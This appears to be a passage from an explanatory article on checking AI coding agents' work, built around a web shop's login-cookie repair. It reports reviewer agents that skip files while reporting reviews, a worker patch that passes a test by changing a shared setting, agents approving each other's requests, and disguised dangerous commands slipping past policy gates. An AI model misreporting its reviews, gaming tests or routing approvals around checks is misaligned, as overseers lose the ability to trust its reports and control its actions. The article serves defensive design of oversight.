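For the logout fault, a good test would log in, move the clock forward 23 hours and confirm that the customer is still logged in. Somebody other than the repair worker should write the test from the owner's request. The software should then confirm that the test fails on the old code, because otherwise a test that always passes would look like proof of a repair.

Even this test would pass if the worker raised `SESSION_MINUTES`, which the payment page also uses. Only a separate test of that page would catch the side effect.

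### A reviewer that sees the change without the explanation

The second check is a review by a worker that had no part in the repair. It receives the owner's request, the diff and the test results, but not the author's explanation. If it knew that the author considered the repair "a simple change in the settings file", it might look for evidence to confirm that. Advani's results suggest that confident language can sway a judge even when the claim is wrong.

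Withholding the explanation isn't enough to make a good reviewer, though. Advani's judges still scored no higher than 0.65 when they saw only the user's requests and the tools' output. The explanation can also reach the reviewer through comments in the code, which stay in the diff even if the software removes the message that accompanies the change.

The reviewer should also be able to read the rest of the repository. A one-number change in `settings.py` looks harmless until the reviewer searches for the setting's name and finds that the payment page uses it. The coordinator still reads no source code, because the reviewer is a worker that can return its verdict in a fixed field and put its reasons in a file for the next worker.

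Yang and colleagues suggest questions for deciding whether to accept an agent's work, and two of them suit the reviewer's brief well:

- Which required outcomes and conditions has the work established?
- Does the evidence belong to this version of the code?

Anthropic adds that a single reviewer tends to concentrate on one type of problem, and recommends assigning security, performance and test coverage to different reviewers. It offers no measurements of how much this helps.

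A review can catch unrelated changes, weakened tests and special treatment for a test customer. It is less likely to catch faults that appear only when the program runs, and it can't correct a misunderstanding in the request.

The reviewer's report may also be false. The agents in Smyth and colleagues' experiment were reviewers, and most skipped files. The shop can use software, as the researchers did, to compare the files the reviewer opened with the files it had to read. This would expose skipped files but not careless reading. In 18% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

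Finally, rejecting a bad patch helps only if somebody can produce a better one, which may partly explain why review alone added just 2 points in ManagerWorker.

### Human review for consequential changes

A person should approve changes that could do serious or lasting harm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends human review for high-risk settings, along with checking evidence and preserving disagreements between agents. In the web shop, high-risk changes would include the release itself and any change to login, payment or customer data. A new front-page banner usually doesn't need approval because the owner can easily remove it.

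The owner should see the test results from the software, the reviewer's objections and a link to the diff. The coordinator's summary isn't a good substitute, because it repeats what a worker wrote about code the coordinator hasn't seen. Disagreements are especially useful, so if the repair worker calls the change safe and the reviewer mentions the payment page, the owner should see both statements rather than a compromise.

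A person can catch errors in the request that no test or reviewer would notice. The owner may know, for example, that the shop's agreement with its payment provider requires unattended pages to close, even if nobody wrote this into the code. But an owner who isn't a programmer will miss most faults in a diff, and anyone who has to approve too many requests will stop reading them.

Questioning a report takes a little time. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A tenth of the cases took more than half an hour.

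The word "approved" in a log doesn't always mean someone has reviewed the work. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code approves a worker's plan in the lead's session "without the lead reviewing it". The worker's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission prompts, so the user may be able to stop a particular action. But it's possible that nobody has considered whether the plan makes sense.

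### Why several agents may not be independent checks

Agreement among three agents about a repair can be weaker evidence than it appears if all three run on the same model, because they may miss the same problems. A model that overlooks the payment page while writing the repair may overlook it again during review. A reviewing model from a different company would probably make somewhat different errors, though both models will have learned from much of the same public code.

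A model may also favour its own patches when reviewing them, which is another reason not to let the model that wrote a patch make the final decision on it.

Agents can also approve one another's requests. Kovrr, a security company, warns that this undermines separation of duties, because agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other". For example, if a reviewer approves a release because the coordinator says the change has already been tested, both agents have approved the release without checking anything.

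Claude Code has some protection against this. It labels messages between agents so that the recipient knows they didn't come from the user, and an agent can't give consent on the user's behalf. In auto mode, the classifier that decides many permissions treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted. These rules prevent an agent from borrowing the user's authority, but they don't make its judgment about code more reliable.

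It is more useful to require the reviewer to support its objections with evidence that software can check. If the reviewer suspects that the payment page doesn't close when it should, it can write a test that opens the page, waits 16 minutes and checks whether it has closed. The result doesn't depend on which model wrote the test. A reviewer that finds no problems can't prove in the same way that there are none, so an agent's approval is weaker evidence than a well-supported objection.

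### A measured separation of duties

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) tests software that divides the path from an agent's request to its execution. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, written as ordinary code with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The attacker is the agent itself, or someone who controls everything it outputs.

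The benchmark contains 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command. Jing compared eight versions of the system, four of which show the main effects:

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
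| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last row comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The totals are similar partly by coincidence, because the five attacks that got through weren't the ones the model had predicted. Better evidence for the sandbox is that switching it off let through 45 of 88 commands, and switching it on never let through a command that had failed without it.

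The simple rules lowered attack success by 55 points, the sandbox, which Jing emphasises, by 23, and everything else in the four-role system by 13. So for disguised commands, most of the benefit came from putting fixed rules outside the model, and relatively little from having four roles.

The division mattered more when the attacker altered a file after the gate had approved it. The system originally blocked 61.3% of attacks that tampered with approvals, and 90.3% once the executor also checked that the file matched the approved one byte for byte. The web shop should likewise tie each approval to one version of the code and let the publishing tool use that approval only once.

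Instructions alone did badly by comparison. Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and 90% to 100% of the disguised attacks still succeeded. These figures count a request for confirmation as a successful attack, on the assumption that the agent would approve its own request. Fewer attacks would have succeeded if an attentive person had answered the requests.

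The study doesn't measure whether agents can review one another's code. The gate checks whether an action is permitted, so it would allow a badly written cookie repair in the right directory. Jing also excludes collusion between agents. The results support fixed rules and a sandbox around the tool that publishes releases well, but the shop still needs tests and reviewers to find bad repairs.

### Accepting the cookie repair

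Suppose a worker reports that it has repaired the login cookie by raising `SESSION_MINUTES` to 1,440. The software runs the 23-hour test, which passes. The reviewer finds that the payment page uses the same setting and writes a test showing that the page no longer closes. The software rejects the patch and sends both results to the worker.

The worker's second patch gives the cookie its own setting. Both tests pass, the reviewer has no further objection, and the software requests the owner's approval because the change affects logins. When the owner approves, the software allows only that version to be released. The coordinator has organised the repair without opening a file, and the decision did not depend on its opinion of the patch.

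A patch that passes the tests and review can still be wrong. Suppose workers consider 100 patches finished, but 20 are wrong. If the tests and the reviewer together catch 70% of the wrong patches and mistakenly reject 5% of the good ones, they reject 14 wrong patches and 4 good ones. Of the 82 patches accepted, 6 are wrong, or about 7%.

In general, if *p* is the share of wrong patches, *c* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of good patches that it rejects, then

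wrong among accepted = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The result depends heavily on how often the workers' patches are wrong. If 40% of them were wrong, the same check would leave 17% of the accepted patches wrong. The chance of accepting at least one wrong patch also grows with the number of patches in a job. If 7% of accepted patches are wrong and the errors are independent, a job with twelve accepted patches has a 60% chance of containing at least one wrong patch.

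Adding a second check with the same catch and rejection rates helps only to the extent that it makes different errors:

| Correlation between the two checks' errors | Wrong among accepted patches |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% |
| 1 (identical) | 7.3% |

A second copy of the same reviewer may therefore barely help, while a different kind of check, such as a test on a running copy of the shop, could remove most of the remaining errors.

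Sending rejected patches back for another attempt leaves the 7% unchanged if the new attempts are as good as the old ones and the check works equally well on them. Either assumption can fail, because feedback may help the worker solve the problem, or it may only teach the worker how to pass the check.

All of these rates are assumptions, and the shop would have to estimate its own. It could add known bad patches to the queue and count how many the checks catch. If they caught 21 out of 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 52% to 83%. With the other assumptions unchanged, between 4% and 11% of the accepted patches would be wrong.
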